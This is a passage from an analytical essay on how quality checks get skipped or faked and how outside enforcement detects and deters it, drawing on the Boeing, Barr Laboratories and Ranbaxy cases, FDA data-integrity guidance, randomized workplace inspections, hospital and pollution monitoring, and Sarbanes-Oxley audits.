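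A quality department can still resist pressure to release. Boeing's quality staff twice refused to accept the rivets, even though this delayed the repair by well over a week. They could point to a defect, and the decision to reject it was clearly theirs. They were never asked to decide about the missing bolts, so their independence made no difference there.

### Boeing's response

In March 2024, after the FAA's audit, Boeing promised to work with employees to correct the quality lapses (Koenig, 2024). When the FAA proposed the fine in 2025, Boeing said it was reviewing the proposal and pointed to the safety and quality plan it had adopted the previous year under the agency's oversight (Michigan Public, 2025).

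Several of Boeing's changes directly address what went wrong at Renton. The company revised the removal instruction in June 2024 and now allows only staff with extra training to create removal records. New members of the door team must watch each task in a set, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. Boeing also added inspections at nine critical points in aircraft production.

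Other changes make it harder for managers to put the schedule first by default. A 737 may no longer move to the next position on the line until staff have finished certain critical work, unless Boeing has assessed the safety risk and has a plan to reduce it. Managers can still use this exception, but they now have to justify moving the aircraft, whereas previously an inspector might have had to justify stopping it. Boeing also tracks how much unfinished work remains when aircraft leave the factory.

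Boeing and Spirit designed extra retention devices that hold the plug in place even without the bolts. Workers cannot fit the wall panels until these devices are engaged, and any bolts they have removed hang in view on short cords. The new design therefore does not depend, as the old system did, on someone remembering to create a record. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start installing it in 2026, once it was certified.

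NTSB board member Michael Graham credited Boeing with at least 20 corrective actions before the accident report came out. He also doubted that the company's earlier systems would have prevented a similar accident even if staff had documented the removal properly. Boeing introduced most of the new measures while the FAA was limiting its output and watching it unusually closely. Rising production will test these measures harder. By summer 2026 the FAA had raised its limit to 47 aircraft a month, close to the 52 that Boeing was building in 2018.

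## Checks that are recorded but not carried out

At Boeing's Renton factory, no inspector looked at the door plug because a record was missing. Someone can also sign for a check that nobody did, and an inspector who only confirms that others have signed cannot tell that the signature is false.

### Why faking a record can pay

Most people who rely on a check see only the record of it. A manager, customer or regulator may read that a batch of tablets passed its strength test without having seen the test done. An analyst who might need a day to run the test can type in a plausible result in a minute.

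Faking the record saves the cost of the check, *c*, but leaves the company with the expected loss from an undetected fault, *pH*, and the risk of being caught. If *q* is the chance that someone discovers the false record and *F* is what discovery would cost the company, faking pays when *c* > *pH* + *qF*. Suppose the test costs $20,000, the expected loss from a fault is $5,000 and discovery would cost $1 million. Faking then pays if the chance of discovery is below 1.5%. An inspector who only reads finished files may have less than a 1.5% chance of catching a fake, because a competent forgery looks like an honest record.

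Drug laboratories have produced misleading records in many ways. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) listed conduct that the FDA had cited since 2014 in warning letters, its formal notices of serious violations. Staff had discarded results, left failures unreported and tested samples "unofficially". Some had signed batch records for reviews they had not performed, or recorded manufacturing steps that never took place. The number of such letters was rising, though this could reflect closer scrutiny by the FDA rather than more misconduct.

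Unofficial tests can be hard to spot. Many laboratories use chromatography, which separates the ingredients of a sample and plots each one as a peak. Analysts first run a standard solution to confirm that the instrument works. According to the FDA's guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), some laboratories have used real product samples in these preparatory runs. An analyst can then see whether the batch would pass before starting the official test. Analysts can also reprocess a finished run, redrawing the baseline so that a peak looks smaller or larger.

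### Testing into compliance

A laboratory can mislead without falsifying any numbers. Suppose a batch is too weak, but measurement error gives it a 20% chance of passing each test. An analyst who may repeat the test up to five times, and report only a pass, will get the batch through about 67% of the time, or 89% with ten attempts. The FDA calls this practice "testing into compliance".

In 1993, a federal court considered when a bad test result means that a batch of drugs has failed. The government had sought an order against Barr Laboratories, a drug maker in New Jersey and New York. It argued that a batch fails if it produces a single bad result that the company cannot explain away. Barr argued that a batch fails only when further tests confirm the bad result. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey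 accepted neither view.

The government's rule would have condemned many sound batches. If a batch undergoes 20 tests and each has a 1% chance of failing by mistake, about 18% of sound batches will have at least one failing result. Some retesting is therefore reasonable, and Wolin set out when a company may do it:

1. Before any retest, the analyst and a supervisor review the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and write down what they find.
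2. If they find a laboratory error, a limited retest replaces the original result.
3. If they find no cause, the laboratory retests more extensively, under a procedure that fixes in advance where testing ends. If the results are still unsatisfactory at that point, the company must reject the batch.
4. If the fault lies in manufacturing, more testing cannot rescue the batch. The company must also investigate other batches that might be affected.

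Barr's rule did not meet this standard. When a review found no cause, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average passed too. Wolin held that two passes out of three were not enough, and that the right number of retests depends on the history of the batch and the product. He also warned that averages hide failures. With a lower limit of 90, results of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, though two of the three fail.

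The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) applies similar principles to retesting. In one example, the first result is 89.5, below the minimum of 90, and seven retests fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The quality unit might release that batch if a full investigation finds nothing wrong. In another example, the first result is 89 and the retests are 90 and 91. These retests pass, but they tend to confirm that the batch is weak. The agency still listed testing into compliance among the practices its inspectors had found.

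Several of Barr's practices were in its written procedures, so they were hardly secret. FDA inspectors had criticised the company after visits in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and Wolin found that problems had persisted through at least four years of criticism. He concluded that the threat of the lawsuit had finally prompted Barr to reform, and he doubted that the reforms reflected a new philosophy. He declined to shut the company down but barred it from distributing 24 products until it showed it could make them reliably. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a later consent order required Barr to tell the FDA about every failing result on reintroduced products for two years, except documented laboratory errors. The case suggests that finding a skipped check may change little until the company faces consequences for it, though much of the evidence that Barr had improved came from its own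 experts and employees.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, sold generic medicines around the world. In August 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a manager, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how much of the company's test data was genuine. World Health Organization inspectors had just found identical results for different patients in an outside laboratory's tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS medicine. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes what followed, drawing on interviews and more than 1,000 confidential documents.

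Thakur's team found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had won approval for and sold in Brazil since 2000. In some countries the company had invented all the data. For some US applications, it had tested small development batches and presented them to the FDA as much larger ones. Kumar told a board committee that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had some fabricated data. He proposed withdrawing the compromised drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. The directors said nothing, and he resigned within two days. Thakur left the following April and contacted the FDA that August.

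The main events, from Eban's account and the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, show how slowly enforcement moved:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | FDA inspectors give Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib a clean bill of health |
| August 2005 | Thakur contacts the FDA |
| February 2006 | Inspectors return to Paonta Sahib and find serious violations |
| June 2006 | The FDA stops considering new applications for drugs from the plant |
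| February 2007 | Federal investigators search Ranbaxy's US headquarters |
| September 2008 | The FDA restricts imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs |
| February 2009 | The FDA requires Ranbaxy to prove that applications from Paonta Sahib are truthful |
| January 2012 | The Justice Department announces a consent decree with independent audits |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty |
| September 2013 | The FDA bars a third Indian plant, at Mohali, from making drugs for the US market |

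The two inspections of Paonta Sahib show how much a tip can matter. Consultants hired to audit Ranbaxy's plants had told the company of violations in 2003 and again in 2005, so the inspectors who found nothing in 2004 had probably missed existing problems. In 2006, a tip had told inspectors where to look. They found that staff routinely discarded raw data, under a written procedure that allowed it, and that test chambers held drug samples with no logbooks to identify them. They found these problems even though the company had almost three months' notice, which senior managers had used, according to Thakur, to produce missing documents.

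Ranbaxy's guilty plea covered a narrower set of offences than Eban's account. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* describes false reports about stability tests, which show how a drug changes over time and so how long it will keep. Ranbaxy did some of the tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It also did tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, that should have been months apart, so the results could not show how the drug was ageing. It had kept some samples in a refrigerator, which would not reproduce the required temperature and humidity.

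The subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to the FDA. The company paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. At the time, this was the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). No executive faced criminal charges.

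The case had taken nearly eight years from Thakur's first message. After hearing from him, the FDA had approved 11 of the 30 drugs that it later restricted in 2008. In late 2011 it let Ranbaxy launch a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and the generic brought in $600 million of sales in six months. The agency said it had to judge each factory separately, and Ranbaxy made that drug at a US plant that was not under investigation. Sales are not profits, but a company weighing up *qF* might reasonably have expected any penalty to come years later and to be affordable.

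### Records that are harder to fake

The FDA's 2018 guidance is meant to make false records harder to produce and easier to find. It is not binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets regulations that are binding. One of its main recommendations is the audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record and when. If Ranbaxy's instruments had kept secure audit trails, an inspector could have compared the true dates of the stability tests with the dates in the company's reports.

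An audit trail is of little use if analysts share a login or can alter the log. The FDA therefore wants each action to be traceable to one person, and the computer system's administrators to be independent of the people responsible for its contents. Laboratories should save every chromatography run as it finishes, including aborted ones, so that a failed trial stays on record. They should keep the original electronic file when a printout would leave out information. Numbering the pages of paper records makes it obvious if someone has removed one.

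A second person must also review laboratory records, and the quality unit should review the relevant audit trails before it releases a batch. Even if the laboratory has good grounds to invalidate a result, it should keep the original on file with the explanation.

These controls work best when an instrument sends its measurement straight to the record. If an analyst types in a weight, the log shows who typed it and when, but not whether the analyst weighed anything. Staff can also switch the controls off. Alston & Bird's list includes audit trails disabled at the time of the inspection.

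### The 787 records and the role of insiders

In April 2024 Boeing told the FAA that workers in South Carolina had recorded tests of the joint between the wings and fuselage on some 787s without doing them. The FAA opened an investigation into whether Boeing had confirmed adequate bonding and grounding, the electrical connections that carry current safely across the joint (Claims Journal, 2024). Boeing began reinspecting every 787 still in production and had to make a plan for those already in service. Its engineers judged that flights were in no immediate danger (Fortune, 2024).

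The head of Boeing's 787 programme wrote to staff that several people had been skipping a required test and reporting it as complete, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA investigating whether Boeing falsified 787 inspection reports*. A worker had noticed something irregular in the test and told his manager, who told senior executives. Boeing stressed that it had disclosed the skipped tests voluntarily.

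At both Boeing and Ranbaxy, an insider knew something that the paperwork concealed. Boeing's managers passed the information on to the regulator, while Ranbaxy's board left Kumar with no way to fix the problem. Fear of the FAA may have helped at Boeing, which was under intense scrutiny after the door plug blowout, although Ranbaxy also had regulators.

Insiders are an unreliable safeguard because they can suffer greatly for speaking up. Ranbaxy accused Thakur of viewing pornography at work. He denied it and said the company had planted the evidence. He later hired guards for his home. His share of the settlement was about $48.6 million, but he had been in touch with the FDA for well over a year before he learned that whistleblowers could receive such a reward. The public also seldom hears about insiders who keep quiet. The FDA's guidance requires companies to fully investigate every tip about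 falsified records, however it reaches them, but this helps only if the people running the investigation want to find the truth.

### Does enforcement cause falsification?

An outside enforcer may encourage some of the dishonesty it is supposed to prevent. The Bedford pilots skipped their control check and had no need to forge a record because nobody asked for one. Ranbaxy, however, forged documents for inspectors. Eban reports that staff backdated one written procedure and left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old, which they would have had no reason to do without inspectors.

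But companies also seem more likely to fake records when they are less likely to be caught. Thakur says a Ranbaxy official told him that the company took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest. The official disputes Thakur's account, but the findings from Brazil and other countries fit it. Regulators there required test data before approving a drug, which gave the company a reason to fake the data, and it apparently saw little risk that they would check whether the data were real.

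Measuring an enforcer's effect also requires counting all skipped tests, whether omitted or faked. Suppose that, with no enforcer, a group of factories openly omits 40 of every 100 required tests. When an enforcer starts demanding records, the factories omit five and fake ten. Falsification has risen from zero to ten, but skipping has fallen from 40 to 15. The objection would hold if the factories instead faked all 40. The result might even be worse, because a false record misleads people who might have taken precautions had they known about the missing test. The Barr and Ranbaxy cases don't show which outcome is more common, since neither provides a count of skipped tests with and without an enforcer.

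### Telling checks from paperwork

Fewer incomplete files could mean that staff are doing more checks or that they have become better at filling in forms. To tell the difference, investigators need evidence outside the control of the person filling in the form. FDA investigators found that supervisors at a unit of Paonta Sahib had signed for critical manufacturing steps on days when they were not at the plant. Instrument logs and purchase records for testing materials can show that other recorded work was never done.

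Invented results may also be too good. Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's US office, became suspicious when the company's data for two drugs matched the brand-name versions almost perfectly, because even two batches of the same drug vary slightly. A lack of failures can be just as suspicious. If honest tests fail by chance 1% of the time, a laboratory has less than a 1% chance of recording 500 passes in a row. An increase in recorded failures after an enforcer arrives may therefore mean that tests are now being carried out honestly.

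Retesting gives more direct evidence. When FDA inspectors sampled Ranbaxy's acne drug Sotret, they found that it degraded long before its expiry date. But a sound product would pass a retest even if the company had invented its original results, so investigators should also compare the new measurements with the recorded ones, allowing for ageing and normal error. To learn whether checking has improved, they would need to retest randomly chosen batches before and after enforcement begins.

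An enforcer could also send a laboratory samples with known faults. Staff who invent passing results will miss all of these faults, most of which real tests should catch. The samples would have to look like ordinary work, or the laboratory could test only those and keep making up the other results.

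## What outside inspections change, and for how long

An enforcer that can tell real checks from invented ones still has to make skipping a check cost the company more than doing it. In the cost model for release decisions, a company does a check unprompted only if the check costs less than the loss it can expect to avoid, or *c* < *pH*. If an outside enforcer detects a skipped check with probability *a* and then imposes a penalty *F*, the company does the check if *c* < *pH* + *aF*.

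### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier example, skipping a $2 million check saved the company $1.5 million on average. To deter skipping, the expected penalty, *aF*, has to be larger than that saving. The enforcer must therefore detect more than 10% of skipped checks if the penalty is $15 million, or more than 30% if it is $5 million. A $1 million penalty cannot deter skipping at any detection rate, because a company certain to pay it would still come out $500,000 ahead.

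*F* includes everything detection costs the company, such as lost sales while a regulator blocks its products. Fines alone can be small. Boeing's $3.1 million fine covered hundreds of violations, and it would close the gap in this example only if the chance of detection were above 48%. A company that skips the $2 million check on ten releases saves $15 million, so a single $15 million fine for all ten would only cancel the gain, even if detection were certain. The FAA's limit on 737 production probably hurt Boeing much more than the fine did.

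### The inspection game

The formula treats *a* as a fixed number, but inspectors may change how often they visit in response to what companies do. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather. His main example is a game between drivers who may speed and police who may patrol, and he argues that regulated industries and their regulators are in the same position.

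When inspectors visit often, companies do their checks. The inspectors then find nothing and, having other uses for their time, visit less. Companies start skipping checks again, which brings the inspectors back. The only stable outcome is one in which inspectors visit some of the time and companies skip some of the time, at rates where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour.

In the release example, assume that an inspection costs the agency $20,000 and always reveals a skipped check, and that catching a skipped check is worth $100,000 to the agency. The company is indifferent between running the check and skipping it when the inspection rate times the penalty equals its $1.5 million gap. The agency is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the skipping rate times $100,000 equals the $20,000 cost of an inspection.

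| Situation | Inspection rate | Skipping rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $15 million, inspection costs $20,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled to $30 million | 5% | 20% |
| Penalty of $15 million, inspection cost halved to $10,000 | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty for skipping checks halves how often the agency inspects but doesn't change how often companies skip. Companies may well behave better at first, but the agency then inspects less until skipping returns to its old rate. Skipping falls only when inspections become cheaper or catching a violation becomes more valuable to the agency. Tsebelis therefore advises anyone who wants fewer violations to change the agency's incentives.

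Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector being free to relax. He accepts that violations would stop if the police patrolled more often than the equilibrium rate, but argues that the police would then want to cut back. If an agency can't cut back, the size of the penalty matters again. Suppose a law requires it to inspect 12% of releases, chosen by lot, whatever it found the year before. A company that skips its checks would then pay an average of $1.8 million if the penalty is $15 million, which is enough to deter it, but only $1.2 million if the penalty is $10 million, which isn't.

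Such a commitment is harder to keep than to make. If it works, inspectors will find very little, and the programme may look like a waste of money, just as the control check can look pointless to a pilot who has never found a jam. Shortages of money or staff can also end the commitment, even if nobody meant to abandon it. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts 1,065 FDA inspections of drug plants in the 2023 fiscal year, 36% fewer than in 2019. The FDA attributed the drop partly to a shortage of investigators. It lists more than 4,000 plants as subject to inspection, so it made about one visit for every four.

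Tsebelis had only indirect evidence that penalties do not matter. He cited a 1978 review in which Nagin found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime or to estimate by how much. Such weak results could mean that penalties have no effect or that their effect is hard to measure. Tsebelis considered the effect of more frequent enforcement better established.

### Injuries after random inspections

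The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident. Frequently inspected workplaces may therefore look more dangerous than others, and an unusual run of injuries usually ends whether or not anyone inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. The study compared 409 of these firms with 409 others in the same industries and regions, choosing the closest match in size where possible.

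Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections harmed sales, employment or survival, though they could not rule out a fall in sales of about 8%.

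Levine and his colleagues took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims because inspections can change how firms fill in their safety logs. In the late 1980s, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Very large manufacturing plants then reported injury rates more than twice as high, according to Levine. Anyone relying on the logs might have mistaken fuller reporting for a rise in injuries caused by enforcement.

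The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers could not identify every firm in Cal/OSHA's lottery. Instead, they compared inspected firms with firms that inspectors had not visited. Inspectors had some discretion, so they may have passed over some of those firms after the lottery selected them. The Department of Labor's reviewers therefore rate the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate, though they note that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

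A larger federal study covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, some of which OSHA chose at random for inspection between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work than those not chosen, in the inspection year and the three years after it. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, which implies a reduction of about 4% at the workplaces they visited. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong.

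*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later analysis of the programme, estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The difference from the 4% figure may arise partly because the later estimate covers a longer period and partly because the 4% figure does not account for OSHA's inspections of 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years.

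These studies probably understate what an enforcer contributes, because the comparison firms also knew that an inspector might come, and some may have been careful for that reason. The researchers measured the effect of a visit, not the effect of having an enforcer at all. They also measured injuries, so they could not tell whether firms had stopped skipping particular checks or had simply repaired a dangerous machine.

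Johnson and colleagues think OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit would do the most good. This is in tension with the case for a lottery, because if an agency inspected only the workplaces at the top of its list, a company that expected to rank low could skip its checks with little fear of an inspection. An agency could target most of its visits and choose the rest at random, though it would then prevent somewhat fewer injuries at the workplaces it visits.

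### Surprise inspections of Indian drug plants

The chance of detection also depends on what inspectors can see when they arrive. FDA investigators usually inspect American drug plants unannounced, but foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA expands unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* (2025). Eban (2019), a magazine excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*, describes what happened when the agency briefly stopped giving notice in India.

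After Altaf Lal became head of the FDA's India office in 2013, he learned that plants were giving employees written instructions to create false records before inspections. Companies arranged the investigators' travel, hotel staff passed on their itineraries, and executives at different firms shared the news in a WhatsApp group. Lal proposed giving little or no notice of any inspection in India, and the FDA agreed that December. His colleague Atul Agrawal began booking investigators' travel through the US embassy, because staff in the India office had been leaking it.

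The first unannounced visit, to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India, was planned for a Monday in January 2014, but Agrawal feared that the date had leaked and moved it to the Sunday before. The investigators found dozens of workers backdating forms for the next day's inspection, with a notebook that listed the documents they still had to forge. At another company's plant, investigators found flawless records of sterility tests on samples that did not exist. During the pilot, the share of inspections that ended in the FDA's most serious classification, "Official Action Indicated", rose by almost 60%.

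If the plants were no worse than before and the FDA chose them in the same way, surprise must have made detection about 60% more likely. In the release example, that would raise a 10% chance of detection to 16% and cut the penalty needed from $15 million to about $9.4 million. But the FDA may have been looking harder, or at more suspicious plants, because Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty to falsifying data only months earlier. The increase also shows only that inspectors found more, not whether plants behaved better once they could no longer prepare.

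There was little time to find out, since the FDA ended the pilot in July 2015. It later said only that it had made the decision after evaluating the programme. Eban points to political pressure on the agency to approve more cheap medicines. If she is right, the pilot's end is consistent with Tsebelis's model, since the enforcer now had less to gain from catching violations, or more to lose.

A second pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, the FDA had carried out 114 pilot inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced), according to the certification organisation NSF's *US FDA* (2025). Pink Sheet's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes the plan as a controlled study comparing announced and unannounced visits. The FDA completed an evaluation of the first Indian phase in April 2023. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022,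 since updated) confirms that the evaluation followed the agreed plan but does not give its results.

In May 2025 the FDA announced it would extend unannounced inspections to more foreign plants, including some that make food. Cooley thought the expansion could eventually cover every foreign plant the FDA regulates, though the agency had not yet explained how it would work.

The share of inspections at Indian plants that ended in the most serious classification fell from 12% in 2015 to 8% in 2025, according to Vision IAS's news summary *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026). Inspections had become more frequent and less predictable, which should have exposed more violations if nothing else had changed. However, the first pilot was still running for half of 2015, so the starting figure may have been unusually high. The FDA may also have visited a different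 mix of plants in 2025. The fall is consistent with better behaviour, but it can't show that surprise inspections caused it.

### What people do while someone is watching

Hospital inspections allow a more direct comparison of weeks with and without inspectors. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can face penalties or lose its accreditation. Because hospitals do not choose the week, patients admitted during an inspection should be much like those admitted just before and after.

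Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared these groups of patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* (Harvard Medical School) that patients admitted in an inspection week were 1.5% less likely to die within 30 days. That is only one or two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but at major teaching hospitals the risk was nearly 6% lower. The difference disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

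Patient survival is harder to fake than paperwork, so the care itself had probably improved. Barnett and colleagues could not identify what had changed. Neither hospital-acquired infections nor preventable pressure ulcers fell, although inspectors pay close attention to both. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were generally more alert because they knew someone was watching. If so, the benefit depended on the inspectors' presence and is unlikely to have lasted after they left.

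Polluters have an easier task than hospitals when they know the inspection dates in advance. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only every sixth day. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air near these monitors on days when they were on and days when they were off. The satellites measured on both kinds of days, so the results did not depend on the regulator's schedule.

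The air was worse on unmonitored days. Zou attributes this to people limiting pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city was more likely to break federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The areas with the largest gaps between monitored and unmonitored days tended to have more wood product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association.

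A polluter who knows the schedule faces almost no chance of detection on five days out of six. If the regulator picked the same number of days at random and kept them secret, the chance would be about 17% every day, at no greater cost. Secrecy would be hard to maintain, though, if the local officials who ran the monitors also wanted good readings. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States for signs that they were being switched off strategically, and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious ones. They consider satellite measurement among other remedies, and it would prevent local officials from controlling the timing.

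### Decay between inspections

Drug plants seem to lapse more slowly after an inspection than hospitals do. In *Decay, shock, and renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used FDA inspection data to track how well plants around the world kept to their quality routines. They found that adherence tended to decay at many plants, though much more at some than others, and that an inspection halted the decay. According to an article from the Carlson School of Management at Siemsen's university, inspections renewed a plant's attention to its procedures, but the improvement then tended to fall off.

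The study is closely relevant to release checks because it concerns the routines that drug makers use to keep their products up to standard. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Gopesh Anand attributed the decay to people becoming lax about following steps, which then makes the product less consistent. The Bedford pilots may have gone through something similar, but unlike them, the drug plants had an enforcer that came back.

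But the researchers could observe a plant only when the FDA inspected it, so they had to infer what happened in between by relating inspection results to the time since the previous visit. The FDA tends to return to plants that worry it, so troubled plants may have had shorter gaps between visits, which would make decay harder to see. Companies that expected a visit after a long gap may have tidied up first, which would also make decay harder to see.

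How often inspectors need to return depends on how quickly the effect of an inspection fades. Suppose a plant skips 5% of its checks just after an inspection, and that share rises by five percentage points a year. With annual visits, it will skip 7.5% of its checks on average. With a visit every four years, the share will reach 25% before the inspector returns, and the average will be 15%. The real increase may not be steady. Anand and colleagues' *Erratum* shows that their model uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection. In such a model, going from one year to two has the same effect as going from two years to four, so much of the decay could come early.

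The COVID-19 pandemic nearly stopped the FDA's foreign inspections, creating an unplanned test of what happens without them. According to GAO, the FDA made three foreign inspections between March and October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that a study led by the economist Emily Cuddy examined foreign inspections from 2012 to 2022 and concluded that the pause may have harmed drug quality. The evidence is hard to interpret because the FDA resumed with high-priority inspections. Investigators who start with the plants that concern them most would likely find more problems even if quality had not changed.

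The California results look different, since injuries apparently stayed lower for at least five years after a single inspection. One possible reason is that an inspector can get a firm to change its equipment. A guard on a saw keeps protecting people even after everyone forgets the inspection, but a laboratory has to repeat a test for every batch. Levine mentions repairs, information from the inspector and greater awareness of safety as ways inspections may have worked, but the study did not separate their effects. If repairs were the main cause, release checks would probably need more frequent enforcement than the injury figures suggest, because someone has to choose to do each check.

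### Weaker motives or fading habits

Inspectors might also do harm if people came to rely on them for motivation. Someone who once did a check out of professional pride may start doing it for the inspector, and stop when the inspector leaves. Evidence on this comes from a study of hospital hand-washing, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which examined a system that used radio signals to track whether each person washed their hands when they should. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals over more than three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. The monitoring company, Proventix, supplied data on more than 20 million occasions that called for hand-washing, Infection Control Today reports.

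The hospitals monitored their own staff, so this was not outside enforcement. But the system made detection almost certain, and it recorded behaviour continuously, which an inspector who visits every few years can't do.

Hand-washing rose after monitoring began, then slowly declined while monitoring continued. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years it was back to its first-month level, which was still well above the level before the programme. The researchers calculated that it would take ten years of decline to lose the whole gain, and advised that managers cannot "monitor and forget". A high chance of detection (*a* in the cost model) was evidently not enough to hold behaviour steady. The penalty (*F*) may have been small, or may have shrunk as staff learned how little happened to people who missed a wash.

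Several hospital units then stopped tracking individuals but continued to count how often people used the soap and gel dispensers. Staats and colleagues report in their abstract that, to their surprise, hand-washing fell below where it had been before individual monitoring started.

The fall in hand-washing to below its level before monitoring suggests that monitoring had weakened some motive people already had, such as a sense of personal responsibility, and KevinMD's account favours this explanation. If people had only lost a habit that monitoring had given them, hand-washing should have returned to roughly its old level. The slow decline during monitoring instead fits fading attention or a fading fear of consequences, because the system that might have displaced people's own motives was in place the whole time, and hand-washing remained higher with it than without it.

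The fall in hand-washing after monitoring ended could have other explanations. Staff may have taken the decision to end monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand-washing. The units that gave up monitoring may also have been ones where managers had already lost interest, so hand-washing might have declined there anyway. Dispenser counts cannot show whether nurses washed their hands less because they had stopped caring or because they thought the hospital no longer cared.

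A better test would randomly select which units stop monitoring, and tell staff in half of those units that hand-washing matters as much as ever. If the message kept hand-washing at its old level, the signal from managers would be the more likely cause. If hand-washing fell below that level in both groups, weakened motives would be the better explanation. The answer matters to an enforcer that expects to lose its funding or powers, because companies might skip more checks after inspections end than if it had never inspected them.

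## Outside audits, and who chooses and pays the auditor

The FDA inspects a typical drug plant once every few years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires large US-listed companies to have an outside auditor examine and attest to their financial controls every year, but the auditor is a private firm that the company hires and pays.

### Companies with and without an attestation

Managers who find a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a serious error into the accounts, are not allowed to call their company's controls effective, even if the company is exempt from getting an auditor's opinion on them. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the main threshold for this exemption has been $75 million of public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. Companies just above and below the threshold should be otherwise similar, so comparing them is a fair way to see what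 the auditor adds.

Exempt companies still have an auditor for their accounts, and the SEC can punish their managers for a false report. Comparing them with non-exempt companies therefore measures only the effect of adding one more outside check. Finding no difference would not show that companies behave just as well without any outside checks.

### Weaknesses that nobody reported

An attestation is only useful if auditors find the weaknesses that exist. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, tested this with companies that later had to restate their accounts, meaning they withdrew and corrected published figures. In every case studied, a control weakness had existed while the accounts were wrong, but only 32.4% of the companies had disclosed a material weakness in their original reports. The rest, and their auditors, had said that the controls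 worked. The share that disclosed had fallen over the years.

This poor record probably makes auditors look worse than they are. Suppose 100 companies have a serious weakness, auditors find 60 of them, and 50 of those companies repair the weakness before it causes an error. If the remaining 50 companies all restate their accounts, only ten of them will have disclosed the weakness. A researcher who looks only at restatements will see a 20% disclosure rate, although the auditors caught 60% of the weaknesses. Rice and Weber warn that their results may not hold for companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

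They also found that companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they needed to raise money, were larger, or paid their auditors more for other services. Companies that had recently changed their auditors or managers were more likely to report them. One would expect this if some auditors hesitate to upset a valuable client, though large companies may also have complicated systems in which weaknesses are easier to miss.

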